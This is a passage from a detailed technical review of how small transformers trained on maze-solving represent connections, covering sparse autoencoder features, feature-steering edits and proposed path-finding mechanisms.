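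In that case the path would contribute very little to the average. In a full 6×6 maze with a path of 12 cells, the prompt has 149 tokens, and the path and its closing marker add 13. If a model went from perfect predictions on those 13 tokens to blind guessing, the average over the sequence would rise by about 0.33, which is almost exactly Terry's increase. By the same arithmetic, a change of 0.01, small enough for rounding to hide, could mean that the probability of a typical correct path token had dropped from nearly 100% to 88%, so the check rules out serious damage but not moderate damage.

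A more direct test would be to count how many mazes each model still solves with the SAE output in place. Spies and colleagues show one maze in which Terry's path stays the same, but give no overall rate. Their code, which they said they would release on publication, would show what the token error measures.

Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the features come from anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) warns that the usual aggregate scores for SAEs often can't show this either, because a network with random weights also preserves some of the sparse structure of its input. The obvious control for mazes is an SAE trained on an untrained copy of Stan. Spies and colleagues do not report one, so the case for learned features depends on what individual features respond to and whether they match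 the trained heads.

### Finding the connection features

The dictionary's 2,048 features are unlabeled, so researchers have to work out which ones stand for connections. Spies and colleagues first compared the features that were active in mazes with and without a given connection. This worked for only some connections, because the relevant features changed by different amounts and many other features also changed, including ones involved in representing the path.

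In the running example, opening 00-10 shortens the path from eight cells to two, so every feature that depends on the path also changes. Opening it also creates a loop, unless another connection closes to keep the maze a tree, in which case that connection's features change too. The features that differ between the two mazes therefore far outnumber those that represent 00-10.

They then switched to decision trees, which classify an example by a series of threshold questions, such as whether feature 250 exceeds some value. Training picks the questions that best separate the classes. Each tree used the SAE activations at a separator to predict whether a particular connection was present there, with 10,000 examples per connection, half with the connection and half without. A feature that merely tends to be active at the same time adds little to the classification, so training tends to leave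 it out. The features that the tree uses are the candidates for that connection.

A connection missing from the maze has no separator, so the negative examples must come from separators that close other connections. The trees therefore learn whether a given separator closes 00-01, which is a narrower question than whether the maze contains 00-01.

Spies and colleagues argue that SAEs have an advantage over linear probes because SAEs require no assumptions about the form of the world model. This is true of learning the dictionary, but the decision trees are supervised classifiers trained on labels the researchers chose. If the network also stored the maze in some other form, such as whole corridors, this method would have missed it.

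### One feature in Terry, two in Stan

In Terry, each connection can be identified from a single feature. A single threshold on that feature's activation almost perfectly distinguishes the separators that end that connection from those that don't. Feature 250, for example, represents the connection 12-13. Each connection therefore has its own direction in the residual stream.

Stan's trees needed two features for each connection. One is specific to the connection and activates at the right separator whichever of the two cells is listed first. The other, feature 1422, is the same for every connection. Spies and colleagues describe it as a somewhat generic semicolon feature, although the examples that activate it most strongly show no obvious trend. They call the combination of the two features a compositional code.

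A second SAE trained on Stan learned the same kind of code, so the two-part structure is not an accident of one SAE training run, but it could still be due to chance in the transformer's training. Stan and Terry are a single model each, and they differ in their number of heads as well as in their positional encoding.

Spies and colleagues speculate that the cause is Stan's learned positional encoding. Stan's residual stream carries both position vectors and information about the maze, and the network may separate the two imperfectly. Terry uses rotary encoding, which does not write position directly into the residual stream.

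The sparsity penalty gives this idea some indirect support. If every separator in Stan contained the same amount of some generic vector, the SAE could reduce the penalty by folding that vector into each connection's direction, just as it does by merging two cells. A separate generic feature is worth its added penalty only if the amount varies between separators for reasons unrelated to the connection, and position is a plausible reason.

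Stan's attention shift may explain why the trees need the second feature. After position 100, the connectivity heads gather the previous connection, so the feature for 00-01 should become active one separator late. A tree that used only this feature would wrongly assign 00-01 to the later separator. If feature 1422 carries some information about position, the tree could use it to reject such cases. Measuring how strongly 1422 activates at different positions would be a simple test of both ideas, but Spies and colleagues do not report this.

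### Why a single probe direction may fail to steer the model

Researchers can also steer with a linear probe by adding the direction it has learned for a connection to the residual stream and checking whether the path changes. Spies and colleagues write that earlier attempts to do this with learned positional encodings failed, and that Stan's two-part code explains why. A probe yields only one direction per connection, and in Stan, pushing the residual stream along that direction would also change the amount of the generic feature.

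For example, suppose the probe has learned 0.6g + 0.8h, where g is the generic direction and h is perpendicular to g and specific to the connection. Adding five units along this direction to a separator adds four units of h, as intended, but also three units of g. Later layers would then receive a vector with the right connection but an abnormal generic component, possibly unlike anything in training.

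The explanation is uncertain. Ivanitskiy and colleagues' 2023 study left interventions to future work and did not report the steering attempts, so there are no published figures on how those attempts failed. Their probes also read the marker that opens the path, while Spies and colleagues found the generic feature at the separators. The explanation therefore assumes that the path marker in the earlier models has a similar two-part code, which nobody has looked for. Alternatively, the later layers may not have used the map at the path marker, which is the kind of case Li and colleagues warn about.

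Turning on a connection-specific SAE feature also pushes along a single direction, so a compositional code makes this steering less reliable but does not rule it out. It sometimes worked when Spies and colleagues edited Stan's features. One advantage of the SAE over a probe is that it learns separate directions for detecting a feature (the encoder weights) and for the vector the feature contributes (the decoder column). A probe is trained only for detection, and the best direction for detecting a connection may differ from the one the network itself writes.

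To compare the models directly, one could train probes at the separators of both and steer with them. If the explanation is right, the probes should work in Terry and do worse in Stan.

### Agreement with the attention heads

For Stan, Spies and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the connection vectors computed from the heads' weights with the SAE's directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They found excellent agreement, but only after subtracting 0.6 times the generic feature's direction from each connection's SAE direction.

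They chose the value 0.6 because it gave the highest similarity, so one parameter of the comparison was fitted to its outcome. This weakens the comparison only slightly, because one number shared by all connections can't align dozens of separate vectors individually, and two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about ±0.04. The correction also makes sense because the head formula omits the semicolon's own token vector and the position vectors, which are likely sources of whatever the separators have in common.

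The head formula leaves out the MLP, but the SAE reads the residual stream after the MLP has run, so the close match means that most of each connection's direction is still the plain sum of two cell vectors. This is some evidence against the conjecture that first-layer MLP neurons write a separate vector for each pair of cells, at least as the main way Stan encodes connections. The MLP could still make a small contribution of that kind, which might be enough for the second layer to use.

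As well as cosine similarity, Spies and colleagues measured how patching each head changes the SAE features. They did this because the network could still work if the direction the heads write differed somewhat from the one the SAE learns, and because the MLP could alter the representation. In Stan, the effects of patching divide the grid among the heads in the same way as the attention patterns and the OV circuits do, for both rightward and downward connections.

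Patching also had clear effects on the connection features in Terry, but Spies and colleagues could not find a pattern in which head affects which connection. They show the cosine comparison only for Stan. Stan has heads with distinct roles and a two-part code, while Terry has a single clean feature per connection and heads whose individual roles are hard to separate. The evidence that heads and features belong to the same mechanism is therefore much stronger for Stan.

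### What the dictionaries do not contain

All the maze-related features that Spies and colleagues identify represent connections. They report no feature for a wall, which is consistent with a map that contains only the listed connections.

The features that Spies and colleagues document encode connections between cells, although in their conclusion they describe the features as encoding "the position in the maze", which could suggest features for individual cells. In an appendix, they show examples of other features and report that both models have the same kinds. The most common kind, such as feature 32 in Terry and feature 2 in Stan, is spread over many tokens and harder to interpret. They suggest that a higher sparsity penalty might suppress it.

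None of these examples has a label for position in the token sequence. The appendix plots what Stan's first-layer heads write when they act on position vectors, but does not link the result to feature 1422. The proposed cause of Stan's two-part code therefore remains a guess about a feature whose meaning nobody has established. The evidence for the connection features is stronger, and they are also the ones that can be switched on and off to test whether the later layers use them.

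## Switching connections on and off inside the model

The connection features show that the first layer writes a map of the maze at the separator tokens. To test whether the later layers read this map, Spies and colleagues ran Stan and Terry on ordinary prompts and changed the activation of one connection's SAE feature partway through the run. They then checked whether the path was correct for the maze with that connection added or removed.

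### The edit, step by step

The first layer processes the prompt as usual. At each separator token, the SAE encodes the residual stream vector x into 2,048 activations. The researchers overwrite the activation for the chosen connection and decode all the activations back into a vector, which replaces x. The other five layers run with these replacements, and the model generates its path one token at a time.

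To switch a connection on, Spies and colleagues set its feature to the highest activation they had observed for it in a small dataset. To switch it off, they set the feature to zero. Because the decoder only adds up feature directions, either edit moves the vector along one direction:

```
x_new = x̂ + (α − f_k) · d_k
```

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x, f_k is the feature's original activation, α is its new value and d_k is its decoder direction. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) also adds back the reconstruction error, x − x̂, so that only the chosen feature changes. Spies and colleagues describe patching in the reconstruction itself. In the example they show, Terry produces the same path with the unedited reconstruction as with its original activations, so the SAE alone did not cause the change after the edit.

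Each intervention edits every separator at once, because a connection missing from the maze has no separator of its own, so there is no natural place to add it. For removals, editing every separator instead of only the connection's own makes little difference, because the connection's feature is almost always exactly zero at the others.

The researchers tested each connection on 200 examples and scored only those the model had originally solved. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the path that solves the edited maze.

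### The 3×3 maze with one connection changed

The example maze has eight separators, at every fourth position from 4 to 32. To open 00-10, we set the feature for 00-10 to its maximum at all eight and leave the 41-token prompt unchanged. The path should then shrink from eight cells to two, with 10 instead of 01 after the origin.

The maze has three other walls, and opening each of them calls for a different path from 00 to 10:

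| Connection switched on | Correct path | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| 00-10 | 00, 10 | 2 |
| 10-11 | 00, 01, 11, 10 | 4 |
| 11-21 | 00, 01, 11, 21, 20, 10 | 6 |
| 11-12 | 00, 01, then 02 or 11, then 12, 22, 21, 20, 10 | 8 |

Opening the connection 11-12 creates a second route of the same length as the old one, so a model that ignored the edit would still be right.

To test removal, we start from a prompt that lists 00-10 as a ninth connection, which makes the correct path 00, 10. The feature for 00-10 is then active at one separator, whose position depends on the shuffled order of the list. Setting the feature to zero there should bring back the eight-cell route. Switching 00-10 off in the earlier prompt would only undo our own edit, because the feature was at zero before we switched it on.

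That prompt describes a maze with a loop because removing a connection can produce a new correct path only if the maze has a second route. In a maze without loops, removing a connection on the path leaves no route to the target, and removing any other connection leaves the path unchanged. In the original example, seven of the eight connections are on the path, and the eighth leads to the dead end at 11. Removal trials must therefore start from mazes with loops, which the training data doesn't contain, so Spies and colleagues gave the models mazes with an additional connection and then tried to remove it.

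### Success rates

Spies and colleagues show one full example, in which they add a connection in Terry. The maze has a wall between cells 12 and 13, and feature 250 represents the missing connection. When they switch it on, Terry behaves as if the passage were open, although the prompt still omits the connection.

Overall, adding connections worked more often than removing them. Adding connections in Stan worked in 35% of cases, the only success rate given in the study's text. Terry's rates appear only in a plot. All removals failed in Stan because it could not solve the unedited mazes with the additional connection.

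Whether 35% is impressive depends on the trials. If the origin and target in the 3×3 maze were random, opening 00-10 would give a strictly shorter path for only 8 of the 36 possible pairs of cells. The old path would still be a shortest one for the other 28, so a model that ignored the edit would score 78%. In larger mazes, too, a single new opening leaves many paths unchanged. Stan's 35% therefore suggests that most of the trials required a new path, in which case a model that ignored the edit would have scored close to zero. Alternatively, the sample may have included many trials where the old path was still correct but the edit made Stan fail to follow it. Spies and colleagues define success only as acting in accordance with the edit, which doesn't show which explanation is right.

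When an added connection changes the path in the right way, that is strong evidence for causal use. Both runs have the same prompt and differ only in a shift of the activations at the separators along one direction, so the later layers must have got the new connection from there. This meets Li and colleagues' weaker causal condition and the two conditions of Millière and Buckner that a probe alone cannot test.

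The outcome is also specific, since a push in an arbitrary direction might well spoil the path but would rarely produce the one route that solves a particular edited maze. The exception is when the target is right next to the origin, as in the example. When Jirpy made mistakes, it often stepped through a wall onto the target. If Stan or Terry did the same when damaged by a push, it would output 00, 10, the same path that a successful edit of 00-10 should give. Switching on the feature for a distant connection at the same strength would show how often this happens.

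Other researchers include controls of this kind in their experiments. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the effects of removing the features that a probe picks out, the features to which the model's output is most sensitive, and a random set of the same size. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compare feature directions with random directions that distort the residual stream by the same amount. Spies and colleagues report no control with random or unrelated features.

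Their edits were still necessary, because a feature can identify a connection almost perfectly and have no effect on the path. The decision trees chose features by how well they classify separators, which is purely observational evidence. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from the language model Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that their observational method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They also predicted the effects of removing single features across four pairs of models and SAEs. Predictions from the model's gradients got the sign right in 91–97% of cases where there was an effect, compared with only 17–35% for predictions from a linear probe.

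### Why Stan fails on longer lists

Stan's failed removals come from its learned positional encoding. A removal trial lists an additional connection, and Stan cannot handle more connections than it saw in training. Spies and colleagues found the same limit when they tested every model in the architecture sweep from which they picked Stan and Terry. On mazes with more connections than the training mazes, only models with rotary encodings generalised at all.

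Token positions may explain why one more connection can do so much damage. If the longest list in training has L connections, its last separator is at position 4L, the markers and endpoints fill positions 4L + 1 to 4L + 8, and the path follows. Another connection puts two cells, a connector and a separator at positions 4L + 1 to 4L + 4, where the training sequences had only markers, endpoints and path cells. It also moves the path-start marker from 4L + 8 to 4L + 12, a position it never had in training. In the 3×3 example, the ninth connection ends at position 36 and moves that marker from 40 to 44.

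Stan's table has 512 position vectors, including one for each of these places, but Stan never learned to combine these vectors with a connection. Its connectivity heads find the two cells of a connection largely by matching the position vectors of separators and cells, which may not match at a new position. Even if the heads found the cells, the later layers would still receive a path marker in an unfamiliar place. Terry's heads can still find the cells because they use distance instead of position.

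A prompt that is too long for Stan also explains the removal result more simply than any property of its features does. Only originally solved examples count, so there may have been no valid removal trials to score. The zero therefore doesn't show whether Stan would respond if one of its connection features were switched off. Smaller mazes would avoid this problem. A full 5×5 maze has 24 connections, and adding one puts its last separator at position 100, which is within the range Stan was trained on if some of the sparse 6×6 training mazes had at least 25 connections.

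Adding a connection through the SAE avoids the length problem because the prompt doesn't get longer and every token stays in a familiar position. The later layers still receive a map with one more connection than the prompt lists. This worked in 35% of cases, even though writing the same connection into the prompt would have made Stan fail. Spies and colleagues conclude that Stan's maze-solving generalises at least partly once the map is separate from the positional encoding. On this view, the later layers can search a larger map than any they met in training, and Stan fails on longer prompts because it has trouble reading the longer list of connections.

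The evidence for this covers only one extra connection at a time, so it is unknown how far the ability extends. An edited map also differs from the one Stan would form from a longer prompt, if it could process one, because the edit adds the extra connection at every separator instead of at a separator of its own.

An internal edit to Stan sometimes succeeds where the prompt can't. With language models, prompting usually works better than internal edits. Jørgensen and Hansen improved SAE steering considerably and still found that asking for a topic in the prompt was more effective. A better positional encoding removes the need for such an edit. On a poster about the maze project, Spies notes that later models with relative position encodings generalise much more strongly to mazes both longer and shorter than those in training.

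### How strongly to switch a feature on

In a variant of the experiment, Spies and colleagues set every added feature to 10 instead of its observed maximum, and still set removed features to zero. The fixed value was mostly less effective, which they take as a sign that the models are sensitive to the size of a feature's activation.

The feature for connection 44-45, the example used for both SAEs, peaks at about 4.7 in Terry and 12.0 in Stan, so the fixed setting of 10 is more than twice the peak in Terry and about 17% below it in Stan. If other connections have similar peaks, this setting was too strong for Terry and slightly too weak for Stan. Setting a feature too high would not matter if it worked like a simple switch. If overshooting did reduce success in Terry, the later layers need the feature's value to be within some range.

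Work on language models supports choosing the strength feature by feature. An influential 2025 benchmark study used a single strength for all SAE features and found that simple baselines steered text better. Jørgensen and Hansen repeated the test, trying 20 strengths per feature and keeping the best. They also chose the features differently, by matching them to labelled data, much as the decision trees do for mazes. With both changes, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a standard method of fine-tuning, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from tuning the strength.

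When steering a feature, its observed maximum is a sensible value to use because activations of that size already occur in the network. Guo and colleagues used gradients to predict the effect of steering, which assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the size of the change. When the change was scaled to the feature's maximum activation, the predicted sign was right for nearly all features. When the change was five times larger, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features.

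A stronger push can also change the kind of effect a feature has. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in the small language model Gemma-2-2B that is most active when the model outputs a disclaimer that it is an AI without feelings. Without steering, 97.2% of its answers to introspective questions contained such a disclaimer. When they pushed against the feature, disclaimers fell to 61.1%, and every answer was written in the first person plural ("we"), up from 5.6%. The text stayed fluent, but a push twice as strong made it repetitive. Their other features did not all behave this way, and one responded almost steadily to stronger pushes. For mazes, a success rate measured at one strength may therefore miss much of what a feature does. Counting successes over a range of strengths for each connection would show whether Stan's 35% success rate is near the maximum.

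### Two connections at one separator

The additions may have a problem besides strength. In training, a separator closes exactly one connection, but after an addition every separator holds two, its own and the new one. The way Stan builds its features makes some of these combinations ambiguous.

Stan's connection vectors are mostly sums of two cell vectors. Suppose we switch on 11-21 in the 3×3 maze. The separator at position 20 already holds cells 10 and 20, and the edit adds 11 and 21. A later layer that detects a connection by checking for both of its cells would find 11-21, as intended, but also 10-11, which is a wall. If the model acted on this, it would go 00, 01, 11, 10, through the wall, instead of taking the correct six-cell path for the edited maze. This explanation for failed additions is an untested inference. If it is right, wrong paths should often cross walls between a cell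 of the added connection and a cell of a neighbouring, parallel one.

One general remedy for interference is to train the SAE so that its features overlap less. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds to the training loss a penalty that grows with the squared dot product between each pair of feature directions. This makes the directions almost perpendicular, with the aim of editing one feature without disturbing the others. It would not help much in Stan if its connections really are sums of cells. The 84 possible connections of a 7×7 grid would then span only 48 dimensions, so at most 48 feature directions could be mutually perpendicular. The penalty would push the SAE towards one feature per cell, and switching on cells 11 and 21 would put the same ambiguous sum at the separator.

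A less disruptive edit would put the new connection at a single separator whose own connection is far away on the grid, or at a token that normally holds no connection. Either edit would also show whether the later layers need the map to be at the separators.

### Why removing a connection works less well

The evidence for the asymmetry comes only from Terry, because Stan's removals are uninformative about it. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on the presence of cues about connections than on their absence. This fits the SAE dictionaries, in which they identify features for connections but none for walls. However, it doesn't explain the asymmetry by itself. If a model treats a passage as open only because of a cue, deleting the cue should close the passage. For the removal to fail, something else must keep the passage open, or the removal trials must be harder in some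 other way.

Removing a connection may fail because the edit doesn't reach every copy of it. Zeroing the feature for 00-10 changes only the separators. The tokens for 00 and 10 are still in the list just before one of the separators, and a head in the second layer or later could gather them again. The separator itself may also hold copies in other active features that the decision trees had no reason to pick out. If the later layers treat a passage as open whenever any copy is present, adding one copy is enough to open it, but closing it requires deleting them all.

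Spies and colleagues did not look for such copies, but other researchers have often found that removing one feature barely changes a network's behavior. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied three features related to philosophical vocabulary in the language model Qwen3-1.7B. Suppressing any one of them at a moderate strength left answers to everyday requests intact. Suppressing all three at once led 7 of 72 outputs to contain text such as recipes with meaningless codes in place of ingredients, so each feature could evidently stand in for the others. Such text appeared in only 6 of 2,400 outputs with random directions of matched size, and in none of 360 when they suppressed other sets of three features.

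Models that process images and video show similar redundancy. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), removing the 50 features most important to a probe that recognises actions lowered its accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while removing 50 random features left it at 19.2%. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing a feature at the image location where it was most active had almost no effect on a classifier. Suppressing it everywhere had a somewhat larger effect but never changed the predicted class. The maze removals most resemble the edit at one location, since a connection's feature is active at only one separator. These networks are very different from Terry, so the results make redundancy in Terry plausible but don't show that it exists.

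Additions are also larger edits than removals. In a full 6×6 maze, an addition writes a feature's highest observed activation at 35 separators, while a removal deletes an ordinary activation at one. Some of the asymmetry may come from this difference in size rather than from how the model uses the map. Adding a connection at one separator, with a typical activation, would be a fairer comparison.

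The scoring also favours additions, because adding a connection can only shorten the shortest path and removing one can only lengthen it. In the 3×3 example, the model needs one correct move to succeed after 00-10 is added, but seven after it is removed. If the edited model had an independent 95% chance of getting each move right, it would succeed in 95% of the additions but only about 70% of the removals. Scoring only the first cell where the old and new paths differ would remove this bias.

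The removal trials also differ in starting from mazes with loops, though the effect of this is unclear. Terry never saw a loop in training, and one could confuse it. But the trials count only if Terry solved the looped maze before the edit, and a successful removal leaves a familiar map without a loop. An addition, by contrast, turns a familiar map into one with a loop. Unfamiliar maps should therefore hurt additions at least as much as removals.

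The rule that the original path must be correct may matter more, because it selects different examples for the two edits. Suppose that Terry sometimes outputs a direct path to a nearby target regardless of walls. In an addition trial, the wall is there at the start, so the original path is wrong and the rule excludes the trial. In a removal trial, the passage is open, so the original path is correct and the rule keeps the trial. Removing the connection then does not change the path, because Terry did not use the connection to produce it. Keeping only mazes that Terry solves both with and without the connection in the prompt would exclude these cases.

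Copies, dose, path length and selection could all contribute, and the published results don't separate their effects. If copies are the cause, Terry may still normally use the connections at the separators and fall back on the list when one is missing, whereas if selection is the cause, Terry solves some mazes without the map.

### Reading a partial success rate

The same uncertainty applies to the 65% of additions that failed in Stan. The edits may have failed because their strength was wrong, because two connections at one separator were ambiguous, or because they missed part of Stan's two-feature code. In that case the later layers could still rely entirely on the map. Stan may also base some of its decisions on cues outside the map, such as the direction of the target. Li and colleagues' definition allows for such a mixture.

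The wrong paths would help to tell these cases apart. If Stan kept to the original path, the edit had no effect on its decisions, either because the edit was too weak or because Stan was using something else. If it took a new path through a different wall, the edit changed the map in the wrong place. If it produced cells that aren't even neighbours, the edit damaged the computation. A single success rate combines these failures and hides any variation between connections, such as a lower rate for those that Stan's heads gather less cleanly.

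Another source of failure could be the particular SAE. Training a second one from a different random start gives a somewhat different dictionary, and an edit that depends on one dictionary is weaker evidence about the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a test for this on an image model. The test uses ablation, which removes a feature, because ablation has no strength to tune. It pairs each feature of one SAE with a feature of another SAE trained on the same layer, removes each in turn, and compares the changes in the model's output. The second removal counts as reproducing the first if the difference between the two changes is at most 0.25 times the size of the first.

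Spies and colleagues trained a second SAE on Stan but report no interventions with it. Repeating the additions with that SAE would show whether the same mazes fail. If they do, the cause is more likely to be in Stan than in the first SAE's dictionary.

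## How a path is computed from the map

Edits to the map can change the path, so the later layers of Stan and Terry must read the map, but this doesn't show how they use it to choose the next cell. A network could look up which cells connect to the current one and prefer whichever lies towards the target, or it could work out the whole route before its first step. Either procedure would sometimes respond to an edited connection. The maze studies have identified a few parts of the procedure these models use, and models trained on other path-finding tasks suggest what the rest might look like.

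### Where the difficulty lies

Ivanitskiy and colleagues split maze solving into single-token tasks. In each, they gave the model the correct sequence up to some point and scored only the next token. On mazes with forks, the percentages of correct predictions were:

| Next token | Hallway, 6×6 | Jirpy, 6×6 | Jirpy, 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First cell after the origin | 67.2 | 86.7 | 60.2 |
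| Random later cell, ends excluded | 92.2 | 99.2 | 88.7 |
| Target | 93.4 | 100 | 95.7 |
| Marker that closes the path | 100 | 99.6 | 100 |

The first step away from the origin is the hardest in every column, but a model can often guess it. Only one of the origin's connections leads to the target, and the cells of a 6×6 maze without loops have 1.94 connections on average (70/36). A model that picked one of the origin's connections at random would therefore be right at least 51% of the time, and 65% of the time in the 3×3 example. Jirpy's 86.7% is clearly better than guessing, but Hallway's 67.2% may be only a little better.

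Later steps are easier, since most of them only continue along a corridor. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, argue that ordinary training favours these easy steps. During training, the model always sees the correct path so far (teacher forcing), so it can predict most cells by finding a list entry that contains the current cell and outputting the other cell in that entry. This shortcut, which they call the Clever Hans cheat, fits the easy steps however much training data there is, but it fails at a start with many branches.

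Forks also differ in how far ahead a model has to look. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, measure this lookahead as the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. At 01 in the example, the target is six steps away but the wrong branch ends after one, at 11, so the lookahead is 1. A model only has to detect the dead end, so a correct path through this maze is weak evidence of search. Saparov and colleagues found that a model trained on random graphs, most of which had a lookahead of 1 or 2, did badly on larger lookaheads. A model trained on an even spread of lookaheads solved nearly all graphs in that range.

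### Heads that find the neighbouring cells

To find the heads behind these predictions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues used direct logit attribution, which measures how much a head's output pushes the final prediction towards the correct token. They normalised each head's output, took its dot product with the correct token's vector minus the average vector of all other tokens, and averaged the result over many mazes.

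The scores, which they show for Hallway, led them to a head in the last layer that attends from the current cell to cells one legal step away. They call it an adjacency head. If the path is at 00 in the example, this head should attend to 01 and mostly ignore 10, which is next to 00 on the grid but behind a wall. In 200 samples, nearly all the attention went to cells one step away along open passages, with a little on other cells an odd number of steps away, such as neighbours behind walls. The first-layer connectivity heads gather the two ends of every connection, and an adjacency head uses connections to find where the path can go next from one cell.

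Another head, in Hallway's second layer, attends to the marker that closes the target specification, regardless of which token the model is predicting. Ivanitskiy and colleagues suggest that a later head then reads the target from the token before that marker, and that the model uses the target to choose a branch and recognise the end of the path.

Attribution cannot show that a head chooses between legal moves, because it compares the correct token with the average of all the others. At 01, a head that raised 00, 02 and 11 equally would score well without helping to choose between them. Comparing the correct token with 11 alone would isolate the choice. Attribution also misses a head that works only through later heads, as the target-marker head would. The probes found no clear map at Hallway's path marker, so its adjacency head may use the separators or the list instead of a complete map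 in one place.

For Jirpy, the evidence comes from the Tuned Lens, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. For each layer, researchers train a linear transformation to estimate the final residual stream from the current one, then convert that estimate into next-token probabilities. Ivanitskiy and colleagues applied this method at the path cells of 50 generated paths. Connected neighbours gained probability relative to neighbours behind walls after layer 2, where the probes recover the map best. The timing suggests that Jirpy uses the map to exclude illegal moves, but it doesn't show how the model picks among legal ones.

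All of this evidence is correlational, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues say of their attribution analysis. Spies and colleagues intervened on the map, but they do not explain how the later layers turn it into a path.

### Working back from the target

The best-tested procedure is the one in Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model, which solves 99.7% of new 16-node trees. They call it backward chaining. The model first copies the goal to the last token position. In each layer after the first, an attention head at that position, called a deduction head, finds the edge leading into the current node and copies that node's parent, so the model can climb five steps in its six layers.

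They tested this hypothesis with causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is right. For instance, the head in layer 3 should write the node two steps above the goal, so its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that share that node. After such swaps, the model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five steps.

In the 3×3 example, five steps back from 10 lead through 20, 21, 22 and 12 to 02. Moving to 02 is correct from 01, but the model would have no layer left to check that the two connect. For longer paths, the tree model builds further chains at register tokens, whose own content it no longer needs, and joins the chains where they overlap. A chain from 10 to 22 and another from 22 to 01 would complete the route. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at the register tokens, performance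 did not change on paths of up to four steps and changed very little at five, but it fell on longer paths. As a fallback, the model's last two layers favour children of the current node that are not leaves. At 01, this alone would favour 02 over 11.

The procedure would need changes to work in a maze. Tree edges have a direction and every node has one parent, so a deduction head has only one edge to find. Maze connections run both ways, so a head at 22 would find both 12 and 21 and would have to avoid going back. At a fork, it would have to follow several branches. Brinkmann and colleagues also analysed only prompts that list edges from the leaves up to the root, whereas maze lists are shuffled.

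Stan and Terry also have six layers, and their first layer gathers the connections, so a single chain would cover five steps, too few for many 6×6 mazes. Jirpy has twelve layers, and its accuracy was roughly the same at all path lengths, including those too long for a single chain. If these models work backwards, they probably join partial routes. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that one layer can learn to find paths in trees if the model writes out its intermediate steps. The maze models write only the path, starting from the origin, so they would have to do any backward work internally.

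Joining partial routes can take far fewer layers than climbing one step per layer. In the models of Saparov and colleagues, the token for each vertex stores a set of vertices reachable from it, and each layer can merge two sets, at most doubling their size. They traced which attention operations mattered in 2,000 inputs and found this merging procedure in almost all examples for the models that had learned the task, but not in an untrained network. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs transformers for directed graphs, and each layer added to these transformers likewise doubles the distance they can check before a move.

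Three doublings would cover the six cells from 02 to 10. But in a connected maze every cell can reach every other, so a list of reachable cells would not help. The network would have to record which cells are reachable from 02 without going back through 01.

### Comparing connections by distance

A network could also choose a direction without tracing a route if it represented roughly how far each connection is from the target. *Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in two-layer transformers trained to find shortest paths in undirected graphs of up to 10 nodes. The prompts list each edge as two nodes followed by a control token, much like a connection and its separator token in a maze prompt. Some second-layer heads attend to the control tokens of edges that contain the current node, and others to the control tokens of edges that contain the target.

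After the first layer, the distances between these control tokens' vectors have a correlation of 0.92 with distances from spectral graph theory. The spectral distances come from the line graph, which has a node for every edge of the original graph and links two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. The eigenvectors of the line graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes its links, give each edge of the original graph a set of coordinates, and nearby edges tend to get similar ones.

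Cohen and colleagues turned this into an explicit procedure, Spectral Line Navigation. At each step, it compares the edges at the current node with the edges at the target and moves along the current edge closest to a target edge. The procedure found the shortest path in 99.32% of test cases, and the transformer found it in 99.42%.

The procedure fails on the 3×3 maze. At 01, it has to choose among the connections to 00, 02 and 11 by their distance to 20-10, the only connection at the target. With one eigenvector, the correct connection has a distance of 0.7711 and the two wrong ones 0.7709, so the procedure takes a wrong turn. With three, it moves to 02 and then straight back to 01. Three eigenvectors give the full route if the procedure is not allowed to turn back, but otherwise no number does. The transformer may have such a rule, because its heads attend less to the edge it has just used.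 The method may be a poor fit for mazes made by depth-first search, which have long corridors.

The evidence that the transformer works this way is mostly correlational. Cohen and colleagues did not edit the vectors to see whether the path changed. They also seem to have raised the number of eigenvectors for each graph until the procedure succeeded, which inflates its score. Their best test compares the model's width with the number of edges. If the model needs one dimension per edge, it should fail on graphs with more edges than its vectors have dimensions. On graphs with up to 45 edges, models of width 64 and above learned the task and a model of width 32 did not. The width-32 model did learn it on graphs with at most 25 edges. The same results might appear if the model used another procedure that stores edges separately.

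### Marking the route in advance

*From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) describes a three-layer transformer that does most of the computation before it has to choose an action. The model receives a record of random exploration in a maze, with one token per move, followed by its current location, and must output the best action. In tree-shaped mazes, it appears to mark the tokens for moves on the path between the root and the reward, starting from the reward. When it has to choose, it checks whether any marked token involves its current location. If so, it follows that path. Otherwise, it moves towards the root.

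When Fang and Rajan let the last layer attend only to tokens involving the current location, the output didn't change. The output got worse when they let it attend only to tokens off the marked path. The model could also choose correctly without attending to the steps between its location and the reward, so it wasn't tracing the route when it chose. In open grids, the same architecture learned to compute the direction to the goal instead.

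In the 3×3 example with 00 as the root, marking would cover every connection except 01-11. At 01, the model would ignore 01-11 and the connection it arrived by, 00-01, which leaves 01-02.

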